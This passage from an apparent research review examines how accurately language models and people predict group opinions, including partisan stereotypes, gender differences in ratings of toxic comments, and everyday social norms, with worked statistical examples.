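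Much of the drop in GPT-4's $\kappa$ may come from the difference in the number of runs. Jeoung and colleagues added one to the count for every option to avoid dividing by zero. On the scale from liberal to conservative, 37% of real Republicans put themselves at 6. If a model places Republicans at 6 in all 20 runs and never places Democrats there, the counts are 21 and 1, and $\kappa$ is $21/0.37\approx 57$. If it does the same in only five runs, the counts are 6 and 1, and $\kappa$ is about 16. GPT-4's published values are 56.65 with the original prompt and 16.18 when the model is asked for reasons. The same 3.5-fold drop appears on five of the ten political questions.

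A lower $\kappa$ also doesn't mean a more accurate prediction. On that question, Llama 2 always predicted 5 for Republicans, close to their real average of 5.11, but got a worse $\kappa$ than GPT-4, which always predicted 6. Comparing the predicted averages before and after each change would better test whether the prompts help.

### Newer models

*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) came closest to repeating the comparison between real answers, people's predictions and models' predictions. It used abstract art and inkblots, which have no familiar partisan meaning for a model to reproduce. Some participants described what they saw, and others predicted what Democrats or Republicans would see. A language model then classified each response by party from its wording.

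The judge, GPT-4o mini, was right 49% of the time for real Democrats and Republicans, which is no better than chance. It was right 65% of the time for people's predictions and 90% for its own. Its score on its own predictions may have been higher because they reflected its own stereotypes, but with a Llama model as judge the figures were still 57% for people's predictions and 84% for GPT-4o mini's. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people exaggerate real tendencies while models invent them. However, the judges found no real tendency for the two parties, so people also seem to have invented a difference, though a smaller one. Both models tested are small and old by 2026 standards.

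Models that answer as individual partisans also tend to produce caricatures. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare hardly depended on their politics, but GPT-4o's changed sharply when the prompt gave it a conservative or progressive persona. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) also reports that simulated publics are more polarized than real ones and vary less within each party. The persona's wording can matter a great deal. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) found that simulated partisans exaggerated the gap between their feelings toward the two parties, and that deleting the persona's statement about those feelings reduced the gap to the level in the election study.

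By contrast, *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that language models understated differences between groups. In two surveys, the differences predicted by the median model were only about a fifth as large as the real ones, and some were reversed. The study compared racial, religious and income groups, among others, so its results are compatible with exaggerated differences between parties. *Population Fidelity* (2026) shows how an average score can hide understated differences. In 157 of 164 comparisons, predicting the overall survey average for every group was at least as accurate as using the models, even though this method assumes no differences between groups.

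Part of the disagreement also comes from how researchers measure exaggeration. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles but 60–69% in the models' answers. A model could produce this result without exaggerating the difference between the political sides if its answers vary too little within each side. Suppose two equally large groups have averages one point apart, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5. Group membership then explains $0.25/(0.25+2.25)=10\%$ of the variation. If a model gets both averages right but its standard deviation within each group is only 0.4, the figure rises to $0.25/(0.25+0.16)\approx 61\%$.

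The studies of moral stereotypes and party positions asked for one answer per question rather than an opinion distribution, and Dias and colleagues found that people exaggerate more when asked for a single answer. Models may also behave differently when asked for a whole distribution. In the study by Gong and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's percentages were too spread out, most for liberals and least for very conservative people.

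## Predicting what women, men and non-binary people find toxic

Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, tested whether guesses about a group's opinions can replace asking its members. Researchers call this perspective-taking. It would be useful for groups whose members are hard to recruit, because anyone can make the guesses. The study used a question with only two answers, so one percentage gives the whole opinion distribution.

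Duan and colleagues chose 120 comments from a large collection of social media posts. The possible victims were women in half of the comments and men in the other half, and a machine-learning model had scored equal numbers as low, medium and high in toxicity. First, 274 women and 272 men each rated 24 comments on a five-step scale from "very healthy" to "very toxic". Each comment received ratings from at least 50 women and 50 men. A comment's toxicity rate among women or men is the share of that group's raters who chose "toxic" or "very toxic".

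The gap between women and men varied by comment. No women and 1.5% of men objected to one that praised women's self-confidence. Another compared circumcision with cutting young girls, and 53% of women but 36% of men found it toxic.

A separate pool of 258 people then estimated these rates. They read the same definitions of toxicity as the raters, picked a ten-point range and set the exact percentage with a slider. Some estimated only women's or only men's reactions, while others estimated both side by side. Duan and colleagues paid each of them $1.60 and mention no bonus for accuracy.

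In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave the task to language models and recruited 97 non-binary people as raters and guessers. The models read the same definitions and answered with a single percentage. Each comment had far fewer non-binary participants, with an average of 15 raters and 3.5 guessers, compared with about 55 raters and 8 guessers each for women and men. Each guesser judged 24 comments, so 3.5 guesses per comment implies about 18 non-binary guessers in total.

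### Guesses compared with direct ratings

Both studies score a guess by its squared error, so a miss of 20 percentage points counts as 0.04 and a miss of 40 as 0.16. They also compare guessing with asking a few members of the group for their own opinions and taking the share who object.

With only one member, that share is either 0% or 100%. If the true rate is $p$, the member objects with probability $p$ and misses by $1-p$, or doesn't object and misses by $p$. The expected squared error is

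$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p),$$

and with $k$ members it falls to $p(1-p)/k$. For a comment that 60% of women find toxic, one woman's answer has an expected squared error of 0.24, equivalent to a miss of 49 points.

People's guesses about a group's views did worse than direct ratings at every budget when a guess and a rating cost the same. The guesses varied less but were biased. People guessed too low for toxic comments and too high for healthy ones, which is consistent with pulling their answers toward the middle of the scale.

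Neither study reports how accurate it would be to answer 50% every time, but Duan and colleagues publish the true rates for eight comments. On the women's rates for those comments, answering 50% every time gives an average squared error of 0.121, and using one woman's own opinion as the prediction gives 0.129. If the eight comments are typical, a single guess from the average participant was less accurate than answering 50%.

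Duan and colleagues found that when a group member's answer cost ten times as much as an outsider's guess, spending a small budget on guesses produced better estimates than spending it on members' answers. Asking outsiders about both groups at once also made their guesses about each less biased.

The best results on a small budget came from combining guesses about a group's views with direct ratings from its members. An algorithm estimated how far each guesser tended to miss on toxic and on healthy comments, subtracted that amount from their guesses, and adjusted the result using one to three direct ratings. A few direct ratings can reveal an error that all the guessers share, which can't be found by comparing guessers with one another.

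### Why a crowd stops improving

Amin and colleagues use a formula for how much a crowd gains from each additional guesser. Let $f$ be the true toxicity rate and $f+\mu+r_i$ be person $i$'s guess. The bias $\mu$ is the average error, and $r_i$ is the rest of person $i$'s error, which averages zero and has variance $V$. Any two people's $r_i$ have correlation $\gamma$, which is positive if people tend to make the same mistakes.

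The average of $k$ guesses is off by $\mu$ plus the average of the $r_i$. Its expected squared error is therefore $\mu^2$ plus the variance of that average. The variance of the sum of the $r_i$ contains $k$ variances, each equal to $V$, and $k(k-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\gamma V$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives

$$\text{MSE}=\mu^2+\frac{kV+k(k-1)\gamma V}{k^2}=\mu^2+\gamma V+\frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}.$$

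Only the last term shrinks as the crowd grows. Suppose guesses are 20 points too low on average, their standard deviation is 30 points, and the correlation is one third. Then $\mu^2=0.04$, $V=0.09$, $\gamma V=0.03$, and the last term is $0.06/k$.

| Guessers | Squared error | Equivalent miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.130 | 36 points |
| 2 | 0.100 | 32 points |
| 6 | 0.080 | 28 points |
| 60 | 0.071 | 27 points |
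| No limit | 0.070 | 26 points |

In this example, the second person reduces the error more than the next four combined, and adding 54 more people after the sixth reduces it by less than two points. A model that always answers about 17 points too high, with a standard deviation of 3 points, has a squared error of $0.0289+0.0009\approx 0.030$, so a single answer from it beats a crowd of any size. Asking it again would gain almost nothing because its variance is already tiny.

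Shared errors can count as either bias or correlation. If everyone guesses far too low on one comment and far too high on another, the bias is large on each comment but may average to zero across the two. The shared errors then appear in the formula as correlation. Amin and colleagues report bias averaged over comments, so a bias near zero in their results doesn't mean the individual predictions were accurate.

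Shared error occurs in predictions about political groups. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) asked Americans to predict, with a single label rather than a percentage, what supporters of other parties would find offensive. Democrats and independents largely agreed about Republicans' reactions, but neither group predicted them well. Adding more Democrats and independents to such a panel would make its answers more consistent but not much more accurate.

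In the toxicity data, people's average guess also improved quickly at first as the crowd grew, then leveled off. This is partly due to the method. Duan, Amin and their colleagues simulated crowds by repeatedly drawing from the guesses collected for each comment. As a simulated crowd grows, its average approaches the average of those eight or so guesses, which still depends on who happened to take part. With the invented numbers above, this would add about 0.008 to the lowest achievable error with eight guessers per comment, and 0.017 with the 3.5 who estimated non-binary people's reactions. Real crowds would therefore keep improving for longer than the simulated ones. Comparisons between one person and one model don't have this problem.

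### One model answer against one person's

In the main comparison, Amin and colleagues found that each of three GPT models had a lower error than a single human guesser for women, men and non-binary people. The models' estimates were less biased and much less variable. People underestimated how many members of each group would object, while some models overestimated it.

People could underestimate how often a group finds comments toxic without thinking its members are hard to offend, if their guesses are too close to 50%. Non-binary raters found the average comment toxic 63% of the time. Someone whose guesses were all half as far from 50% as the true rates would guess about 56% on average, 6 or 7 points too low, even though their guesses for harmless comments would be too high. Duan and colleagues found this pattern in the guesses about women and men.

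One model answer predicted the share of women who would find a comment toxic about as accurately as asking three to five women would. On the eight published comments, asking three women would give an average squared error of 0.043 and asking five would give 0.026, equivalent to misses of 21 and 16 points. A model this accurate is a reasonable substitute for a handful of raters, but thirty raters would be far better than either, with a typical miss of less than 7 points.

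Amin and colleagues tested models from several companies, with 1 billion parameters or more, and found that whether the model or the person predicted more accurately depended on the model. Larger models were usually better, but some mid-sized ones beat larger ones from other companies. Averaging predictions from different companies' models reduced the error modestly, but it often remained higher than that of the best single model.

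The training that turns a base model into a chatbot reduced one of the two main kinds of error, variance, and increased the other, bias. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, variance fell from 0.033 to 0.001 and average bias rose from 1 point to 10. Mistral's Ministral 3 14B changed in the same way. When each model gave one answer, the chat versions had lower total error because the drop in variance outweighed the extra bias. They also have less to gain from repeated sampling.

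### Why a member of the group can lose

A model can predict women's reactions better than a woman can if researchers ask her only for her own opinion. Her answer is honest, but a single vote is a poor estimate of a 60/40 split, just as one voter is a poor election poll. If $p$ is the share of women who find a comment toxic, the model is more accurate whenever its squared bias plus its variance is below $p(1-p)$, the expected squared error of a single vote. This is easiest on comments that divide the group.

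A woman asked to estimate what percentage of women find a comment toxic has to generalize from the women she knows. Amin and colleagues describe a group as a mixture of communities with different reactions. Suppose half of a group is young and half old, and 80% of the young and 40% of the old find a comment toxic. The true rate is 60%. A member whose acquaintances are 90% young would estimate $0.9\times 80\%+0.1\times 40\%=76\%$, even if she knew exactly how each community reacts.

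They also derive a limit on this error. Write $w_c$ for the real share of community $c$, $q_c$ for the share in the guesser's mind, and $f_c$ for the community's toxicity rate. Then

$$\text{bias}^2\le \left(\sum_c w_c(f_c-f)^2\right)\left(\sum_c \frac{(q_c-w_c)^2}{w_c}\right).$$

The first factor measures how much the communities disagree, and the second measures how badly the guesser has misjudged their sizes. In the example they are 0.04 and 0.64, and their product is 0.0256, exactly the square of the 16-point error. If the communities agree, misjudging their sizes causes no error. The limit no longer applies if the guesser imagines a community that doesn't exist, because that community's $w_c$ is zero. A model that relies on a stereotype could make this error.

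A model's training data covers many more people than anyone knows personally, so the model may have a more balanced picture of a large group than a person does. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Amin and colleagues didn't measure the models' picture of each community.

People were worse at predicting the reactions of groups they didn't belong to. Error increased most when women predicted men's reactions, and less when men predicted women's. Amin and colleagues suggest that two biases reinforce each other when people judge outsiders. Someone might know mainly the more tolerant members of the other group and also apply their own high threshold for what counts as toxic. If each bias lowers the estimate by 10 points, the estimate is 20 points too low and the squared error is 0.04, compared with a total of 0.02 if the two errors were squared separately.

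The data are consistent with this account but don't test it, because the experiment can't separate the two biases. Anything else that made people worse at predicting other groups' views would produce the same pattern. The paper's example is men underestimating women's objections to harassment, but being an outsider mattered less when men predicted women's views than when women predicted men's.

### Narrow and rare groups

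Amin and colleagues showed the models' lead over people for groups that each make up about half the population, and for one much smaller group with few raters. To study narrower groups, they used DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by more than 100 people. Nobody had guessed other people's ratings, so this part of the study has no human baseline.

All 16 models became less accurate as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Errors were also generally larger for less common racial and age groups. For example, they were larger for Black raters than for white raters. Sparse or stereotyped training data is one possible cause.

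The small number of raters may also contribute to the error. Dividing 100-odd people by education, gender and race leaves few in each group. If only ten people rated a conversation that 30% of their group would call unsafe, a correct prediction of 30% would still typically differ from the measured share by about 14 points. The same problem affects the toxicity results, where models were slightly less accurate about non-binary people, whose reference came from 15 raters instead of 55.

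Small samples can't be the whole explanation, because narrowing a group didn't always increase the error. Several models were more accurate for Generation Z men with no more than a high school education than for Generation Z as a whole. Accuracy seems to depend more on how much a model has learned about a group than on how many labels define the group.

### Predicting which comments divide two groups

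A predictor can score well without distinguishing between groups. On the circumcision comment, someone who guessed 45% for both women and men would be within 10 points of each rate but miss the 17-point difference between them.

Amin and colleagues therefore ran a test that removes what the two groups have in common. For each comment, they subtracted one group's true rate from the other's, did the same with the predicted rates, and correlated the two sets of differences. A predictor that always gives both groups the same number gets no credit on this test, however accurate that number is.

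Women and men who estimated their own group's reactions achieved a correlation of 0.265. The best model, GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning, reached 0.343, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People who estimated the other group's reactions had the highest correlation, at 0.353. They made larger errors in estimating each rate, but were at least as good at identifying which comments would divide women and men.

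People were better than most models at predicting how men and non-binary people differ in what they find toxic. The correlation was 0.312 for people, compared with 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1 32B, 0.071 for Qwen3 32B with reasoning and 0.075 for GPT-5.1 with a lot of reasoning. GPT-5.1 matched people only when it reasoned less. The human estimates came from men judging men and non-binary people judging non-binary people, so they show that each group knew something about itself, but not that any one person could describe the difference.

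The evidence for this human advantage is modest. Amin and colleagues report p-values of 0.020, 0.028 and 0.030 for the three models above, which match a one-sided test on about 120 comments. A two-sided test would leave only the first below 0.05. They also compared people with 19 models, so some low p-values could be due to chance. But the human score came from very few non-binary guessers, which adds noise to the predicted differences and probably lowered the correlation, so the real advantage could be larger.

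Neither people nor models could predict how women's and non-binary people's ratings differed. Amin and colleagues conclude that the two groups largely agree, and put the spread of the true differences at 0.032. If that is a standard deviation, it is implausibly small, because with 15 raters a single non-binary person changes a comment's rate by almost 7 points. If it is a variance, the standard deviation is 18 points, and much of that would be sampling noise. Either way, the failure to predict these differences is weak evidence that the groups agree.

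### When reasoning makes predictions worse

Writing out a chain of reasoning before answering sometimes increased the models' error, especially for predictions about non-binary people. When Amin and colleagues read the reasoning, they found that the models often stopped estimating how many people would object and started deciding whether the comment met the definition of toxicity.

One comment included the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH". Qwen3 32B predicted that 42% of non-binary people would find it toxic, reasoning that they weren't the target. In fact, 89% did, apparently because they objected to the comment's hostility regardless of its target.

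Reasoning tended to lower the predictions, so its effect on accuracy depended on how high a model's predictions were without it. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B predicted an average rate of 79%, well above the true 63%, and lowering its predictions made it more accurate. Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano were already below the true rate, at 61% and 59%, and reasoning made them less accurate.

In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models estimate first how a broad population would react to a text, then whether a particular person's background would shift that reaction, and finally what that person would answer. Models that reasoned explicitly about the person's background predicted the shifts better than models given only a demographic profile.

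The two findings are compatible. Wang and colleagues had every version of the model reason about the text and varied what it reasoned about, whereas Amin and colleagues switched reasoning on and off. Asking explicitly for the crowd's reaction may also keep a model from giving its own verdict instead.

### Whom demographic prompts help and hurt

Amin and colleagues asked models for a percentage, but researchers using persona prompts more often ask a model to answer as a member of the group. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested such prompts on 23 open-weight models, which rated how offensive, polite or intimate texts were. When the prompt included no demographic profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated raters.

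Adding a profile improved base models' match with every racial and gender group. It also improved chat models' match with white raters and men, but worsened their match with women and with Black and Asian raters. The drop was largest for offensiveness, where telling a chat model to answer as a Black person lowered its match with Black raters by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to moving 30% of its predicted answers one step further from those raters' answers on the five-step scale.

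The chat models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters, whose average offensiveness rating was 0.052 above the overall average. The profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. The profile for women raised the models' ratings by 0.039, although women's ratings were only 0.003 above average. Occhipinti and colleagues read the answers from token probabilities, so percentages written by the models might show less exaggeration.

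More detailed profiles don't reliably help either. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested every combination of the available attributes with five small models. Agreement with human raters peaked at one to three attributes. Some profiles improved four of the five models on toxicity, but for most models no profile helped with offensiveness or politeness. The peak is partly a result of choosing the best score at each length. With the eight attributes in the toxicity data, there are 92 ways to choose one to three and only one way to use all eight, so short profiles had many more chances to score well. But selection can't explain why the full profile was significantly worse than no profile for most models on toxicity.

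Asking a model what a group thinks can work much better than asking it to impersonate the group. Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, used comments from the same collection as Duan and colleagues. When Llama 3.1 8B played a man judging comments for himself, its labels agreed little with the majority of women, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.44 when they asked the simulated man what women would consider hate speech. The change had little consistent effect on the two other models they tested.

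Llama's predictions for women and for men were also too similar. They agreed with each other at 0.86, while the majority views of real women and men agreed at 0.65. Llama had become better at predicting each group but had lost much of the difference between them. Another model, Nemo, simulated men and women who agreed at 0.68, close to the human figure, but their labels agreed with real people's no better than chance.

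Wang and colleagues found that demographic information barely improved predictions of one person's answer but clearly improved predictions of averages, partly because individual answers are noisy enough to hide small improvements. Demographic profiles also reduced the models' tendency to overestimate how many texts would draw few objections. Without profiles, models predicted that 37% of the texts would each draw objections from fewer than 10% of people, when only 17% did. With profiles, the predicted share fell to about 26%. Telling a model that people differ seems to help even when the model has little information about how a specific group differs.

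### From toxicity to political and moral opinion

A group's views on toxicity are relatively easy to predict because the raters and the guessers share a definition, and the comment itself contains most of the information needed. In the three datasets that Wang and colleagues studied, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about a text. Someone who knows how people in general react to an insult therefore knows most of what they need to predict how women or men will react.

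Meister and colleagues used survey questions chosen because groups often disagree on them, so general knowledge about people helps less in predicting the answers. Amin and colleagues warn against extending their result to political orientation, cultural values or moral judgments without testing it. Even for offensive language, predicting reactions across party lines may be harder than predicting them across gender. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Democrats and independents predicted each other's reactions reasonably well, but Republicans were worse than either at predicting the other two groups.

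## Predicting social norms: comparing models with people's own ratings

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) asked language models how appropriate Americans find everyday behavior, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. One model came closer to the average answer than any of the 555 people in the study. That is a much bigger lead than models had on survey questions or toxic comments. However, the people in this study were giving their own opinions, not predicting other people's answers.

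The ratings come from a survey of Americans recruited through Prolific in January 2023. It combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to make 555 pairs. Each participant rated 50 pairs from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each pair received about 40 ratings. Strimling and colleagues described the same scale to the models, told them to imagine that a number of Americans had rated the pair, and asked for the average rating to two decimal places. They asked each model five times per pair and averaged its answers.

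| | Average error | Average error, rounded | Participants beaten | Participants beaten, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The paper's abstract gives scores of 100% for GPT-4.5 and 98.7%, 97.8% and 96.0% for the other models. GPT-4.5's score is based on predictions with decimals, while the others are based on predictions rounded to whole numbers, the only kind of answer participants could give, so its score isn't comparable with theirs. With its predictions rounded too, GPT-4.5 beat 553 of the 555 participants.

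The models' predictions correlated closely with the real averages, at about 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.94 for GPT-4.5 and 0.95 for GPT-5. GPT-5 had the highest correlation but a larger average error than GPT-4.5, which is possible because predictions can be too extreme and still correlate highly with the real averages. For example, if the true averages are 3, 5 and 7 and a model predicts 2, 5 and 8, the correlation is perfect but the average error is 0.67.

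GPT-4.5's largest error was on waving to a friend in one's own room. It predicted a rating of 3.02, but people's average was 7.72. The other three models were all within 1.2 points, so the error seems specific to GPT-4.5. Its next largest error was on reading in church (2.73 predicted, 6.43 actual). Claude Sonnet 4's prediction there was 4.08 points too low, while GPT-5's was 1.62 too high. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants were thinking of hymns and scripture, and that the models treated reading as something a person does alone during the service. All four models rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there as less acceptable. Their errors were correlated across the 555 pairs of behavior and setting (0.29 to 0.60), so averaging their predictions would leave much of the error.

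### The score of someone who knows the norm exactly

Suppose that everybody knows the average rating of every pair perfectly. They would still give different ratings when asked for their own opinions, because some people are stricter than others. If the ratings of a pair follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average distance between one person's rating and the mean is

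$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.8\,\sigma.$$

The median standard error of the averages was 0.32. With 40 ratings per pair, that implies a standard deviation of $0.32\times\sqrt{40}\approx 2$ points. An honest rater would therefore be about 1.6 points from the average, more than twice GPT-4.5's error, without being wrong about anything. (The true figure is probably a little lower, since ratings near the ends of the scale aren't normally distributed.)

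The percentage of participants each model beat is even less informative than its average error. Each participant's score is an average over 50 pairs, so most of the luck averages out. If the 50 deviations are independent, the scores of these perfectly informed raters have a standard deviation of only 0.17 points, and nearly all fall between 1.2 and 2.0. A model that missed by 1.2 points on average would beat 99% of these raters, even though it would be much worse than any of the four models tested. Real participants varied more, since 4% of them did better than Claude Sonnet 4's average error of 0.95.

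In a 2025 blog post, *LLM knowledge of social norms*, the mathematician Olle Häggström takes the opposite view, calling the comparison "rigged in favor of humans" because human judgments define the right answers. Although people as a group do define them, this helps any individual little, because each participant supplies only about a fortieth of each average and isn't trying to match the other participants' ratings.

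It is more informative to compare the models with the average of several people's ratings. If the ratings are independent, averaging $k$ of them cuts the error from 1.6 to about $1.6/\sqrt{k}$. Claude Sonnet 4's error would then match that of averaging three or four people's ratings, and GPT-4.5's that of averaging five or six. That accuracy is useful to someone who would otherwise ask one colleague, but it sounds much less impressive than beating all 555 participants.

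Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, measured how many people's ratings of words must be averaged to beat GPT-4's. GPT-4 and new groups of human raters judged, for example, how positive a word is or how much it sounds like what it means, and Trott correlated their ratings with published averages. GPT-4 beat about 70% of individual raters on how concrete words are and 80% on how positive they are. Beating GPT-4 took the average of two raters for how related two uses of a word are, three for concreteness, five to eight for how much a word sounds like its meaning, and eleven for positivity.

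In that study, GPT-4 and the raters received nearly the same instructions, and neither was told to predict an average. But even with identical wording, a model that has learned from many people's writing may give something close to a typical answer when asked for its own, whereas a person gives only their own.

### When the same baseline is hard to beat

People's own ratings are not always an easy baseline for models to beat. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared models with 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated 150 pairs on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. In the average society, GPT-5 was closer to the mean rating than 55% of respondents were. The figure was 46% for GPT-5.4, 58% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82% for Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5, it ranged across societies from 5% to 94%.

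The same version of GPT-5 had been more accurate than 99.1% of the Americans. Its error in the American survey was 9% of the scale's length, compared with 17% in the 90 societies. One reason is that its ratings of the 150 pairs were too extreme, with a spread 1.58 times that of the real averages. They were also 0.32 points too harsh overall. Cultural distance can't explain the whole difference, because the error was 16% even in the group of Western countries. The two surveys also used different pairs and different kinds of respondents (70% of the later sample were students), so it's hard to say how much each cause contributes.

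The models predicted differences between societies poorly. The predicted differences were less than half the real size, and their correlation with the real pattern averaged 0.23 to 0.33, whereas a perfect predictor would have reached about 0.90. The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behavior such as talking. People might do no better, but the respondents' ratings can't be used to test this because respondents gave only their own opinions. A Swede who rated singing on a bus wasn't estimating what people in Japan think of it.

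### Is a rating already a prediction?

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differ, but argue that people who rate appropriateness are reporting what they take the shared norm to be more than expressing a personal preference. On this view, every participant was in effect estimating the norm, and a rating far from the average is a bad estimate.

The wording of the question gives this reply some support. Participants rated whether a behavior is appropriate, not whether they like it, so someone who hates football may still rate shouting at a football game as appropriate. The reply would be less convincing for a question about abortion or taxes.

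But a person's own rating can differ from their idea of the norm, which is evidence against treating one as the other. Strimling and colleagues cite research on pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly believe that most others don't share their private view. For example, a man may approve of women working outside the home while thinking that other men disapprove. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes recent methods that measure people's own views and their perceptions of the norm separately, and points out that a group can have more than one norm. If half of the participants rate something 2 and the other half rate it 8, a model that predicts the average, 5, gets a perfect score, while every participant is off by 3 points. It would be odd to conclude that the participants don't know their own society's norms, or that 5 is the norm.

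Participants also disagree because they interpret the same short phrase differently. One may picture somebody reading a psalm in church and another somebody reading a thriller, though they could agree completely about how acceptable each is.

How much of the reply has to be true for the models' win to mean something? Suppose a participant's rating differs from the average for two unrelated reasons. One is a mistake about the norm, with standard deviation $a$, and the other is everything personal, with standard deviation $b$, so that

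$$a^2+b^2=\sigma^2=4.$$

If asked to predict the average, the participant would leave out the personal part and miss by about $0.8a$. GPT-4.5, whose error is 0.68, would still beat this person if $a$ is above 0.85. For that, mistakes about the norm need to account for only about 18% of the variance in ratings. The threshold is 26% for GPT-5 and 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The reply therefore only needs to be partly right. All four models estimate American norms better than the typical participant if a third of the disagreement comes from people misjudging the norm, but none do if the share is a tenth. The published ratings fit both cases equally well. The calculation also assumes that people can set their own opinion aside and turn their impression of the norm into a number without adding new errors. Studies of how people estimate percentages suggest that they would add some, which would make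 the models look better by comparison.

### Asking people to predict the average

A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle this. Researchers would randomly assign participants to two groups and have the first rate the pairs as before. The second group would answer the question given to the models, predicting the first group's averages using decimals, and would be paid more for closer predictions. In studies of partisans, paying for accuracy often changed guesses little, but here it would also make clear that the researchers want the average, not the participant's own opinion. If a third group gave both a rating and a prediction for each pair, the difference between the two would show how much of a rating reflects personal opinion. Strimling and colleagues themselves propose giving people and models the same prediction task.

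Economists already pay people for judging norms. In a method Krupka and Weber introduced in 2013, participants rate how appropriate an action is and earn money if they choose the most common rating. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) uses Krupka and Weber's definition of a norm to compare judgments of a person dividing money with someone else and of a language model doing the same. The method would need to change for the purpose here because participants try to guess each other's guesses, so the most common answer could differ from the average of people's honest opinions.

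Eriksson and colleagues may have already run part of the experiment. They cite a 2026 article by their own group as showing that models estimate everyday American norms more accurately than most participants do, but they don't mention whether those participants predicted the average or gave their own ratings. The result would answer the objection only if the participants predicted the average.

A study of common sense comes close to a matched comparison and has a very different result. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) asked people and models whether they agreed with statements such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and whether most other people would. The 2,046 participants judged 50 statements each, and the 35 models judged all 4,407. Each person and model received one score for how often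 their own answer matched the majority's and another for how often they correctly predicted the majority's answer. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two.

On that measure, 25 of the 35 models did worse than the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5% of people, and Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third. Most of the models were old by 2026, and Nguyen and colleagues read the answers from token probabilities, so current models writing out their answers might do better. The yes-or-no format also removes an advantage that models had in the study of norms. A person who mildly agrees and a person who strongly agrees both match a majority that agrees, whereas on a ten-point scale at least one of them would differ from the average.

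The ranking doesn't measure prediction alone, because half of it depends on holding the majority's opinion. But the answers show that people can distinguish their own opinion from what most others think. When asked whether an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, 89% of participants agreed, and every participant, including those who disagreed, expected most other people to agree. If the researchers had treated each person's own answer as a prediction, they would have marked 11% of participants wrong, even though those participants had correctly predicted the majority's view.

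## When the target is people's mistaken guess

Researchers who compare models with people usually judge a prediction by how close it comes to what the group really thinks. But some want a model to predict what people would guess about the group, even if the guess is wrong. In *The Perception Gap*, for example, 85% of Republicans agreed that properly controlled immigration can be good for America, but Democrats' average guess was 52%. Suppose a language model plays a Democrat and estimates the Republicans' answer. A researcher using the model to find out what Republicans think wants it to answer 85%, but one using it to simulate Democratic respondents wants something like 52%.

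No answer can be right for both. Write $t$ for the true share, $h$ for people's average guess and $m$ for the model's answer. Then

$$|m-t|+|m-h|\ \ge\ |h-t|,$$

so the model's two errors add up to at least 33 points here. An answer of 70% is 15 points from the truth and 18 from the Democrats' guess.

As in any simulated survey, the simulated Democrats' guesses should also vary as much as real ones do.

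### How hostile each party thinks the other is

Two of the studies that test models this way use data from *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans* (Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues, 2020). In November 2018, a nationally representative sample of 1,056 Democrats and Republicans rated how warmly they felt toward each party and how "evolved and civilized" its members were, on scales up to 100. They also estimated how the other party would answer.

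A person's bias is the rating they give their own party minus the rating they give the other one. For example, if Republicans rate their own party 45 points warmer on average, and Democrats think the difference is 69 points, Democrats overestimate the bias by 24 points. Democrats' actual overestimate was about 24 points for warmth and 33 points for the "evolved and civilized" ratings. Republicans overestimated Democrats' bias by 25 and 38 points, respectively. Each party thought the other was about twice as negative as it was.

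Moore-Berg and colleagues also found that people who thought the other party was more hostile were more likely to want to keep their distance from it and to support policies that violate democratic norms. A simulated electorate whose members judged each other correctly might therefore behave differently from a real one. Lees and Cikara found a similar bias in seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 people in total. People consistently overestimated how negatively another group viewed their own group's actions when the groups were competing, but not when the groups were cooperating.

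### Simulated partisans with life stories

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, asked whether a model playing a Republican answers as Republicans do or as Democrats imagine they do. The overestimates are a good test of this. A model that uses the same picture of Republicans when it plays a Republican and when it plays a Democrat guessing about Republicans will show no overestimate, whether that picture is accurate or a caricature.

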